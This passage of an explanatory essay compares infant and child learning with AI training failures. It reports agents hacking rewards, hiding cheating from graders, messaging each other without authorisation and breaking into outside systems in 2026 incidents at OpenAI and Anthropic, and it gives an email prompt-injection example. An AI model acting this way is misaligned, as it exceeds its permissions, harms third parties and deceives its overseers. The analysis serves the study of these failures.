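To check that age wasn't responsible, Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues later compared 26 crawlers and 25 walkers, all 12 months old (*Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific*, 2008). Both groups had crawled for three months or a little more, and the walkers had been walking for just over one month. The researchers first found each infant's limit, the steepest slope the infant could manage at least two times out of three. This limit averaged 20 degrees for crawlers and 12 for walkers. They then set slopes relative to each infant's limit and recorded how often the infants tried to go down in their usual posture.

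| Slope | Crawlers' attempts | Walkers' attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | 92% | 99% |
| 10 degrees below the infant's limit | 75% | 97% |
| At the limit | 33% | 89% |
| 10 degrees above the limit | 15% | 75% |
| 50 degrees | 2% | 58% |

These figures combine trials in which mothers encouraged their infants with trials in which mothers tried to stop them. Even when their mothers discouraged them, the walkers attempted the 50-degree slope 48% of the time. They also hesitated less than the crawlers. On slopes 10 degrees above their limit, walkers waited five seconds on average before starting down or running out of time, compared with 18 seconds for crawlers.

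In the 2000 study, Adolph placed 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap and offered them a toy on the other side. She tested each infant both sitting and on hands and knees in the same session, some sitting first and others crawling first. They had been sitting for 104 days on average and crawling for 45. When the gap was too wide for them, they fell in on 19% of sitting trials and 61% of crawling trials. Six of them tried to crawl across every gap, including one 90 centimetres wide. The infants learned little from falling, at least that day. When an infant fell and the experimenter immediately offered the same gap again, the infant tried again 88% of the time.

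Kari Kretch and Adolph obtained a similar result in 2013 with a sheer drop of adjustable height. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) reports that new walkers in that study stepped over the edge of a 90-centimetre drop on half of the trials, while experienced crawlers of the same age refused drops that were too big for them. The walkers probably didn't step over just because they trusted an adult to catch them, since the crawlers also had an adult beside them, and infants tested over many weeks became more cautious even though someone had caught them every time.

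### What the infants had learned

In Medical Xpress (2012), Adolph rejected the familiar explanation that crawling teaches infants to fear heights, because that fear shouldn't disappear when a baby stands up. Experienced walkers would also go down a large drop backwards or by some other method, which doesn't look like fear.

She proposes instead that infants learn how far they can lean before losing their balance, and that this limit differs for every posture. A sitting baby pivots at the hips, a crawling baby at the wrists and a walking baby at the ankles, and each posture uses different muscles to pull the body back. An infant who has learned the limit for one posture therefore still has to learn it for the next.

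However, in 2005 David Witherington and colleagues found that new walkers avoided the visual cliff, a drop covered with strong glass, more consistently than experienced crawlers did. Karasik and colleagues object that the glass makes the test too forgiving, since a baby who would have fallen from a real drop can put a hand over the edge, feel something solid and retreat.

In *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants’ Avoidance Behaviour*, Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020) tested 102 infants without glass over the drop. Each infant wore a loose safety harness and had one trial at a 75-centimetre drop and one at the edge of a tub of water. Infants who had been walking longer were no more likely to avoid the drop, as they should have been if walkers have to learn about edges from scratch. Walkers who fell and walkers who stayed on the platform had both been walking for an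 average of 1.86 months. Age and how long the infants had crawled did predict who would avoid the drop. Burnay and colleagues concluded that infants keep what they learned by crawling and only need to recalibrate it for the new posture.

The disagreement is real, because recalibrating ought to be quicker than starting again, and Adolph's infants learned no faster the second time. Her 1997 study has the advantage that it followed the same infants from crawling to walking. Burnay and colleagues compared 44 different walkers, whose age and crawling experience were related, and when they analysed both together, the range of uncertainty for each included no effect. They also used the same height for everyone, so the drop was harder for some infants than for others. Still, their result makes it risky to say that nothing carries over. It is safer to say that new walkers often misjudge slopes and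 drops they judged well as crawlers, and that researchers disagree about how much the earlier learning helps them recover.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A well-known experiment with an AI system looks similar. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level, avoiding enemies on the way to a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which also ended the level. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

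This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps a skill in a new situation but uses it for an unintended aim. The reward formula was correct, since it gave reward only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between them, much as flat ground did not reveal the differences between the four-legged robot's gaits.

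The researchers separated the two rules by placing the coin at random during training, and the more often they did this, the less often the agent ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that even limited variety could be enough. An agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. A newer experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), tried to correct the agent's goal without giving it more rewards. The agent first trained with the coin on the right, then continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward. The researchers report that it generalised to the correct goal, while a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels did not.

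### Why the two failures should not be merged

The new walker and the CoinRun agent both did well in familiar conditions and badly after a change, but different things went wrong. Describing them both as learners who failed to generalise would miss this difference.

| | New walker on a slope | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The infant's posture | The position of the coin |
| What still worked | The aim of getting across, as far as anyone can tell | Running, jumping and avoiding enemies |
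| What failed | Judging whether the slope was safe | Heading for the coin |
| What helps | More practice at walking | Levels where the coin is not at the end |

The last row has practical consequences. An infant who keeps walking on ordinary floors gradually becomes a better judge of slopes. The agent could play another million levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and this training would not correct its behaviour, because running to the end would still earn the full reward. Someone who used the infant as a model for the agent would wrongly recommend more experience of the same kind.

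Variety helps in both cases, but for different reasons. Winding paths gave the soccer robots a wider range of movements. Moving the coin made running to the end a losing strategy on some levels, without teaching the agent anything new about running.

The infant's aim isn't entirely clear either. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda mention that when experimenters placed new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, about half the time the infants stood up, walked over the edge and fell. They could have slid down if they had wanted only to reach the bottom, so perhaps they also wanted to walk. But even if they did, they misjudged the slope, and the agent's failure doesn't involve that kind of mistake.

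Popular Science's *Why DARPA wants its robots to think like kids* describes an imaginary toddler who learned to walk on a ship's rocking deck and struggles on dry land. Like the infant on the slope, she knows where she wants to go, but her movements are suited to a moving floor.

### Habits set off by the wrong cue

Adults make a mistake that looks even more like the agent's. A woman who drives to work every weekday sets out for the market on Saturday and ends up in the office car park. Psychologists call this an action slip. A familiar cue sets off a well-practised routine while the person's attention is elsewhere. She drove competently and wanted to go to the market all along, and she turns round when she notices her mistake.

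A person who slips while walking still has an aim to return to, but the agent that runs past the coin may not, because its training never required it to prefer the coin to the end of the level. We would need evidence that it pursues the coin in other circumstances before calling its behaviour a slip.

The same check works for a language model that applies a trained routine in the wrong place. In an invented example, post-training has rewarded a coding model for finishing every repair by running the program's tests. A user asks it to explain a program and not to run anything, because the tests send real emails. The model runs the tests anyway. All three comparisons fit this one event, but they predict different behaviour when the situation changes:

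- If it resembles an action slip, the model should leave the tests alone when the usual cue is missing, for example when the user pastes in the code without its test folder. A reminder just before it acts should help too.
- If it resembles CoinRun, the model should keep working towards a passed test. With the test folder gone, it might write new tests and run those.
- If it resembles the infant on the slope, the model should follow the instruction when it can tell what a command will do, and fail with an unfamiliar tool whose effects it misjudges.

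Developers could also give the same request to a copy of the model saved before post-training. If that copy can follow the instruction and doesn't run the tests, the habit probably came from post-training. Developers could then add training examples in which the test folder is present and the right response is to leave it alone, much as the CoinRun researchers moved the coin.

Even if a model's error met every criterion for a slip, the model would differ from the driver in how it recovers. She notices her error at the car park because she still means to go to the market. The model still has the user's request in its text, but the same policy that just ran the tests also decides what it does next. When the text shows that emails have gone out, the model may correct itself or carry on, and developers have to test which it does.

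## Learned skills combined in ways nobody taught

The coding model that ran the tests applied one trained routine in the wrong place. Many tasks need several skills at once, and a learner that combines them can do something that none of its training examples contained. Suppose developers have trained an agent to search a mailbox, summarise long discussions and send messages, and it does all of these well. A user asks it to update a client on a project. The agent takes three steps that would each have been fine in some other task: it finds an internal discussion of the client's unpaid bills, summarises it accurately and sends the client the summary.

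The agent lacked a limit, meaning a rule about when to use a skill. In training, its summaries may always have gone back to the person who asked for them, so it never had to learn who else may read one. A learner can also have a limit but break it when a cue, such as the word "confidential", is missing.

### How children build larger skills from smaller ones

The psychologist Jerome Bruner described how infants assemble skills in *Organization of Early Skilled Action* (1973). The infant first intends some result but has little idea how to get it. This intention sets off acts the infant can already perform, in a clumsy order. Feedback smooths the sequence until it needs less attention, and the infant can then use the whole sequence as one part of a larger act.

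In one experiment, Bruner handed infants one toy after another. By 12 months, many expected more toys and were good at storing the ones they had. Some stored toys with their mothers. The infants already knew how to take and let go of objects, and they applied those skills to a new problem.

Bruner (1974), in *Course of cognitive growth*, called it a truism that a young child can perform nearly every simple act an adult can. Children still have to learn to combine these acts. He suggested that young children seem distractible because their separate acts don't yet belong to a plan.

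Kurt Fischer's 1980 skill theory describes in more detail how children combine skills. Fischer arranged skills in levels, from physical actions through representations to abstract ideas, with each level building on the one below. For example, an infant who can look at a doll and grasp one as separate skills learns to use looking to guide the grasp. Children can also join skills of the same level into longer chains. Fischer defined a skill by the person and the situation together, so a child who can do something in one setting may have to rebuild the skill in another. This fits Adolph's finding that infants judged slopes well while crawling but badly when they first walked.

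*No new skills without existing skills, but these skills* (2012) argues that even walking and talking have precursors in what the child could already do. On this view, a toddler who does something startling is usually combining familiar actions in a new way. The toddler who put the tax papers in the bin already knew how to pick up paper and drop it into a bin. Practice alone would not have prevented this, because she could become very good at picking things up and dropping them without learning which papers her parents need.

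Bruner's infants start with an intention of their own and select acts to carry it out, whereas a language model is given its task by a user or a training program. The model's developers may not know what result it is actually working towards.

### Teaching a model to combine two skills

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to combine skills or only makes it more likely to use combinations it already knew. This is hard to settle with ordinary tasks, because the pretraining text may have contained similar combinations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing the skills.

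The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. In the first stage of training, they showed a version of Llama 3.1 the definition of a function and asked it to work out the result. They kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions and trained the model on what was left, so it had to learn what each name stood for.

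The notation g(f(x)) means applying f to x and then g to the result. If f removes repeats and g appends a reversed copy, "tihess" becomes "tihes" and then "tihessehit". Applying g first gives "tihesehit". A model that computes each function perfectly on its own can still fail if it skips one or applies them in the wrong order.

In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final string and 0 for anything else. They trained some copies of the model on single functions and others on pairs, and trained another copy to imitate its own correct answers to problems with pairs. The test problems used functions left out of the second stage.

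| Second-stage training | Correct with two functions | Correct with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating correct answers to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two at once.

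Before training on pairs, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination, for example by working out only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this error disappeared, and the most common remaining error was a mistake within a single function.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the ability would carry over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned only the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of the puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on the string problems, including pairs, it solved 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. Another model that had the same training on strings but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, so the general ability to combine skills helped only when the model already had the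 skills that the task required.

The researchers also tested whether the original model could find the same answers with enough tries, allowing about a thousand attempts per problem. With five functions, the trained model's lead over the original grew from 4 percentage points on one attempt to about 25. If training had only made existing answers more likely, the extra attempts should have closed the gap.

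### When the combination doesn't appear

Other experiments support the finding that practising skills separately is not enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, but never on a problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in almost all cases they failed problems that required both.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of practice using lists and other ways of storing data. One copy of a model practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another practised whole sequences of operations. Practising sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations, but practising single operations improved performance little or not at all on sequences that mixed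 insertions with deletions.

They give two reasons why a model that has learned single steps can fail when it has to combine them. Small errors add up, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete only about 36% of 20-step problems, if the errors are independent. Earlier steps can also produce intermediate results that never came up when the model practised single steps, so the model creates a distribution shift as it works.

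But Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) describe their result in *Select and Improve* as "in tension" with that of Yuan and colleagues. They used worked examples to teach a small model to solve single arithmetic problems with relabelled numbers. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, in which each answer fed into the next, but it made no progress. When the worked examples had included some two-problem chains, reinforcement learning substantially improved the model's performance on the longer chains.

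A likely explanation is that the two teams started reinforcement learning at different difficulties. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve already. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three or more. If every attempt fails and earns 0, training has no success to reinforce. A walker that never happens to take a step has the same problem.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. With reinforcement learning alone, the model stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. After a warm-up on worked examples of combined functions, it reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, accuracy rose from 48% to 61%. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on mathematical problems joined in pairs and tested them on problems joined in threes. A model with four billion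 weights scored 69%, compared with 40% for one trained on the separate problems.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that models learned from worked examples how to combine operations, and that reinforcement learning preserved this ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. A handful of examples was enough if they had no shortcut solution, while ten times as many with shortcuts had no effect. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations in a model with good basic skills, but only made existing solutions more frequent in a model that had memorised combined answers.

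So reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if certain conditions are met, including that the model has good basic skills and succeeds at least occasionally. The disagreement is mainly about how much help the model needs from worked examples.

Varied training may also help a model handle new combinations. OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand* describes a model that learned to link instructions such as "put red on blue" with the movements of a robot arm. The full training set paired five colours with eight actions. When the researchers left out more of these 40 combinations, the model made more errors, especially on combinations missing from its training. The researchers compare this with a toddler who learns "red" faster from many red objects than from one red truck. The comparison is plausible, but the experiment did not test toddlers.

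In these experiments, any function could follow any other, and there was no combination the model was supposed to avoid. They show how a model can come to use its skills together, but not whether it also learns when it shouldn't. To find that out, we need cases in which a combination did harm.

### What OpenAI found in its agents' training

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned tasks, communicated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) looks for causes in how the company trained and tested the models.

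One cause was that training had rewarded cheating, a form of reward hacking. In one training task, for example, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later searched the reasoning that the agents had written before acting, and found that complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident.

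Some training tasks had no authorised solution. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes one that required a social media post to show a particular time, which the agent's tools could not set. The agent found an unauthorised workaround and earned the reward. An agent that stayed within its permissions and reported the problem would have failed the task.

OpenAI also blames persistence. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents were also more likely to join the discussions when OpenAI let them reason more.

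An invented example shows how training can produce such persistence. Suppose an agent is stuck and can either stop, which always earns 0, or carry on, which earns 1 about once in 500 attempts. Carrying on earns 0.002 on average, which is more than 0, so over many attempts training favours it. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers a similar explanation, which its author calls speculative. Many training tasks have no user the agent could tell that it is stuck, so admitting it never earns a reward. Even if developers reward such admissions on short tasks, the agent may learn never to admit defeat after working for a long time.

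The obvious remedy is to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken or impossible, and OpenAI says it is expanding its use of scoring that does this. Rewarding agents every time they give up would teach them to abandon hard tasks they could have solved, so the score should depend on whether the task is really impossible, which developers often don't know.

The communication between agents probably grew out of legitimate teamwork. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate. One agent would leave a note, often as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and start using the same place for messages. Training then reinforced the habit. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious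 forms, such as sharing data, became more common.

OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from training with the official tool. The explanation is reasonable, but the company inferred it afterwards from records. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without any teamwork and see whether it still left messages for other agents.

Teamwork and persistence fit this mechanism well. Both are useful on ordinary tasks, and OpenAI wanted its models to have them. The agents had learned to cooperate and keep trying, but they had not reliably learned to cooperate only on a shared task, or to stop when the remaining options were not allowed. Cheating is different because it was never acceptable, and the agents learned it from the reward itself.

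### The dispute over the innocent child

In August 2026, Northeastern University asked several experts how to understand this incident and similar ones at Anthropic. Ranganathan supported his comparison with a confused child by arguing that a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can mistake one for the other. For example, an agent summarising an email may read the words "forward this message to every contact" and obey them. He attributed many of the problems to human error, such as a badly configured test environment.

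Aguirre objected that a human who did the same would have committed felonies, and called the systems "inherently unpredictable". The security expert Bruce Schneier was willing to say that the systems had gone rogue but preferred "genial genie behavior", a reference to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that. Simon Willison, a programmer, thought the real scandal was that the companies hadn't been watching.

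Others objected to the word "rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody called it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, argued in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. He thinks the word suggests that the companies could have done little to prevent the attacks. He says software will try every available route to its goal if nobody specifies what it may not do.

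These descriptions are partly about blame. Aguirre's point about felonies is about how serious the acts were, not how training produced them. Willison could be right about the companies whether or not the agents were confused. The comparisons to a child and a genie, and Desai's point about unstated limits, do suggest causes, which we can compare with the agents' recorded reasoning.

### What the agents wrote before they acted

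Unlike a confused child, who doesn't know that she is breaking a rule, some of the agents mentioned the rule in their own text. As the agents prepared to attack Hugging Face, one wrote that the target was "potentially outside intended scope" and that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". It then returned to the goal of finding a solution. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they expected it to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

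Other agents read the same messages and refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." This suggests that the models were able to recognise the boundary.

The attempts at concealment are even harder to explain as innocent confusion, because a toddler who thinks she has tidied up has no reason to hide the bin. OpenAI found that agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the automated grader, and that they explicitly stated this aim in their reasoning.

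Recorded reasoning is limited evidence, because the companies and investigators chose which passages to quote and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences its actions. But once an agent has written that an action may be unauthorised, that information is available for its next decision, and in those cases the agent went ahead anyway.

Ranganathan's technical argument is stronger than his comparison. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to permit anything. The first agent still followed the rule that it needed permission, but it did not check who was giving it. This resembles the email example, because the agent treated text as an instruction when it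 should have treated it as information.

A child can make the same mistake. For example, a boy might know that he needs permission to take biscuits, but when his older sister tells him to go ahead, he may honestly believe that she is allowed to decide. His parents can explain that only they can give permission, and the explanation may also cover the television and the garden gate. OpenAI is building training tasks in which the agents should distrust unauthorised instructions. It will have to test whether they also do so when messages look different from those in training.

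The genie comparison has a different weakness. A genie stops once it has granted the wish, but many of the agents kept working for days after obtaining the answer their task required. They had read a published description of the test, which led them to expect a second check on whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version didn't make that check, so the extra work could not improve their scores.

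A later experiment gives Desai's account some support. OpenAI repeated the kind of test involved in the incident with the software and standing instructions that its customers' agents get. The instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100, so clear limits may help a great deal. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so we can't tell how much the stated limits contributed. Unstated limits also can't explain why some agents crossed a limit they had written down.

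### When the pretence was false

In four cases in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during "capture the flag" tests, in which the player breaks into a computer to find hidden information. Fortune (2026) reports that the models received a fictional scenario. Anthropic explains that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

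Breaking into a computer is acceptable only in such an exercise, and the models had been told they were in one. In July, Anthropic therefore blamed the test set-up more than the model, saying that Claude had mistaken the real targets for parts of the exercise. The company contradicted this explanation in September, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

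Children's pretend play seems like a natural comparison. In 1987, the psychologist Alan Leslie discussed a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone. The child talks into the banana but still knows what it is, and won't be surprised when someone eats it. Leslie argued that the mind keeps the pretence separate from the child's beliefs about real bananas and telephones. The child has two descriptions of the same object and can return to the true one at any moment.

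Someone else had told the Claude models that the real thing was a toy, so they weren't pretending in that sense. A closer comparison would be a boy whose father hands him a working phone, says it is a toy and suggests that he call the fire brigade. If he dials and nobody answers before his father takes the phone back, he has made an honest mistake, which matches the explanation Anthropic gave in July. If someone answers and asks for his address, and he carries on with his story about a burning house, he has ignored good evidence that the phone works. This is closer to the September explanation.

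The boy and the model may ignore the evidence for different reasons. The boy may trust his father or enjoy the game too much to stop. A language model does much of its reinforcement learning in artificial settings, where it is usually right to assume the surroundings are artificial, and stopping to ask usually brings no reward. That could teach a model to explain away signs that a target is real. Anthropic's finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

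This problem is awkward to test for. Developers can tell a model that it is in a simulation, add increasingly strong signs that the targets are real, and record when it stops. But the signs have to be fake for the test to be safe, so a model that dismisses them will be right. If developers reward it for finishing the task, they will strengthen the habit they are testing for. They would have to reward the model for stopping to check, even though no safe test puts anything real at risk.

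## Doing what was said or rewarded, not what was meant

Training that rewards a system for finishing a task can strengthen behaviour its designers never wanted. Getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and a system can do it without any understanding of what they did intend. Sims's tall creatures fell over because falling scored well, and nothing in them represented his hope that they would develop clever limbs.

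Children sometimes do something that looks similar but depends on understanding what the speaker meant. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, once told his five-year-old son to put the phone down. The boy put it down on the table and kept watching videos. "It's clear that he knew what I meant," Ullman told the science website BOLD. His son had found a loophole, a reading of the request that fits the words and suits the listener, who knows the speaker meant something else.

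In both cases the learner meets the stated requirement but misses its purpose. Sims had to change how he measured speed to fix this, whereas Ullman could have added "and stop watching" to the instruction. Anyone who wants to correct an AI system needs to know whether the problem is in the measure or in the wording of the instruction.

### Sweets for toilet training

In *An Economist's Guide to Potty Training*, the economist Joshua Gans recalls rewarding his children with sweets for using the toilet. He started his first daughter on jelly beans and moved up to chocolate frogs. She responded by sitting on the toilet for hours until she went. As her control improved, she learned to hold some back and spread it over two or three trips, which could triple the number of frogs she received.

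When her brother's turn came to be potty trained, both children got one or two jelly babies each time he succeeded. The daughter, then four, encouraged him to sit on the potty and showed him books. Then her parents discovered that she was also giving him large amounts of water. At 11, she explained on NPR's Planet Money (2010) that "the more that goes in, the more comes out."

The parents gave sweets for each success on the toilet, but they wanted a boy who could manage by himself. A reinforcement learner could also have exploited this gap, but it would probably have learned to do so slowly. It would have had to give the boy a drink by chance, receive a sweet perhaps an hour later, and then connect the two, which is a hard case of credit assignment. The girl already knew what drinking leads to, so she could plan. Her memory at 11 is weak evidence of exactly what she thought at four, but planning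 is a more plausible explanation than many random trials.

Her brother later found shortcuts too, apparently without meaning to cheat. At night he wore training pants with pictures that vanished when wet. Each dry night earned him a point, and seven points earned a book or a toy. After a week of seemingly dry nights, his parents found five wet pairs in his bedroom bin. He had been getting up, noticing that the pictures were gone and putting on a fresh pair. His parents then required him to wake up in the pair he had worn to bed. He started taking the pants off at night, and one morning they were dry but the bed was wet.

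Gans says there was "nothing malicious in this", because the boy thought his task was to produce training pants with pictures on them. If so, he was trying to do what his parents asked but had misunderstood it, rather than exploiting a loophole or acting by blind trial and error. His parents eventually dropped the pictures and rewarded him for having no accidents, which took some months to work.

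### Praise for sweeping, in numbers

The writer Brian Christian tells a similar story about his friend Tom Griffiths in the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*. Griffiths's young daughter swept the floor with a toy brush and pan and put the rubbish in the bin, and he praised her for sweeping so well. She immediately tipped the rubbish back onto the floor to sweep it up and be praised again.

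Suppose each sweep earns praise worth 1 and each spill earns nothing. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less than immediate ones. With a discount of 0.9, a reward keeps 0.9 of its value if it comes one step later, 0.81 if it comes two steps later, and so on. Sweeping once and stopping is worth 1. Sweeping and spilling in turn earns praise on every second step, so its value is:

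1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

A learner that wants as much praise as possible should therefore keep emptying the bin.

Christian says Griffiths should have rewarded the state of the kitchen instead of his daughter's actions. Suppose he gives her a reward of 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor. If she sweeps once and leaves the floor alone, she earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Sweeping and spilling still earns only 5.3, because the floor is dirty half the time.

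However, rewarding only the final state can leave a beginner with nothing to learn from. Christian describes Danish researchers who trained a simulated cyclist in the 1990s. A reward for reaching the destination would have been useless until the cyclist got there by chance, so they added points for moving towards it but didn't subtract any for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles as fast as it could, earning points on the half of each circle that took it closer.

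### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults of this kind to the form of the extra reward, and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives every situation a number called its potential, written Φ. The extra reward for each step then depends only on the potential before and after it:

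F = 0.9Φ(next) − Φ(now)

The 0.9 is the same discount as before. This method is called potential-based shaping.

If the dirty floor has a potential of 0 and the clean floor a potential of 1, a sweep earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and a spill earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The spill comes one step after the sweep, so it counts for −0.9 and the two cancel exactly. The girl therefore gains nothing from the cycle, however often she repeats it.

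Sweeping once and leaving the floor clean also comes to zero. The sweep earns 0.9, and each later step on the clean floor earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Discounted and added up, those small losses total −0.9. So shaping on its own gives the girl no reason to sweep, and the parents still need a main reward for what they want:

| What earns reward | Sweep once, then leave the floor clean | Sweep and spill for ever |
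|---|---|---|
| Each sweep | 1 | 5.3 |
| Each step that ends with a clean floor | 10 | 5.3 |
| Shaping alone | 0 | 0 |
| Clean floor plus shaping | 10 | 5.3 |

This works for any task because the shaping terms cancel, except for one. The potential of each situation after the first is added to the total when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and after discounting the two amounts are equal. Over an endless sequence of steps, only the potential of the starting situation remains. The learner can't change where it started, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

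Shaping is still useful, because the learner finds out sooner whether it is making progress. For the cyclist, the potential could increase with closeness to the destination. Moving closer would then earn a reward at once, and riding back would take the same amount away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that no other kind of extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. A designer who adds points in some other way needs further knowledge of the task to be sure that the best policy hasn't changed.

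But the guarantee covers only the extra reward. If the main reward is wrong, shaping faithfully preserves the mistake.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of reward hacking, in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race.

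The agent found a lagoon and circled there, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The reappearing targets served the same purpose as the rubbish that Griffiths's daughter tipped out. Shaping could not have helped, because circling was the better way to earn the main reward.

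This was reward hacking by trial and error. The agent received only a score, so it had no instructions to misread. OpenAI suggested letting such an agent learn from human players, since nearly all of them would try to complete the course. It also suggested having people rate the agent's attempts, or training the agent on many racing games so that it could learn their usual goal. OpenAI warned that this last method could also go wrong. An agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

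Human players could have circled in the lagoon too, but they already know what a race is, which the game's scoring doesn't specify.

### Reward as a message

Parents likewise expect a child to see past the reward to its purpose. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, imagine a two-year-old, Alex, whose parents give him candy the first time he uses the toilet. Alex might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be the right thing to do, since his parents rewarded him for it.

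Ho and colleagues asked adults to train virtual dogs to find out which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. The dogs had to follow a path to a house on a nine-square grid and stay out of the garden. Each adult saw 24 single steps, each by a different dog, and responded to every one on a scale from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to a few treats.

Of the 39 adults in the analysis, 36 gave feedback that contained a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the dog back to where it started with a net gain. For example, a dog could walk up the path, cut through the garden and return to the start. The scale ran from −1 for a shock to +1 for treats, and this loop earned the dog 1.20 on average, even after punishments for entering the garden. A dog that maximised treats would have kept repeating the loop, like the boat, and never entered the house.

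Ho and colleagues tested 80 more adults to see whether people treat praise as a message but are more careful with treats and shocks. Half used only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half used only spoken praise and scolding. In the first group, 36 of the 40 people produced positive reward cycles, as did 35 of the 40 in the second. People still tended to use reward as a message in later experiments, where they taught dogs that improved over time and then programs that really learned from the feedback.

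In the first experiment, though, people's messages varied. Fifteen people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise by pacing up and down. Neither style would work on a learner that only maximizes reward.

People seem to think about punishment in much the same way. *Punishment* reports that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, as long as it communicates something. A learner that counts only losses would give such a punishment a value of zero.

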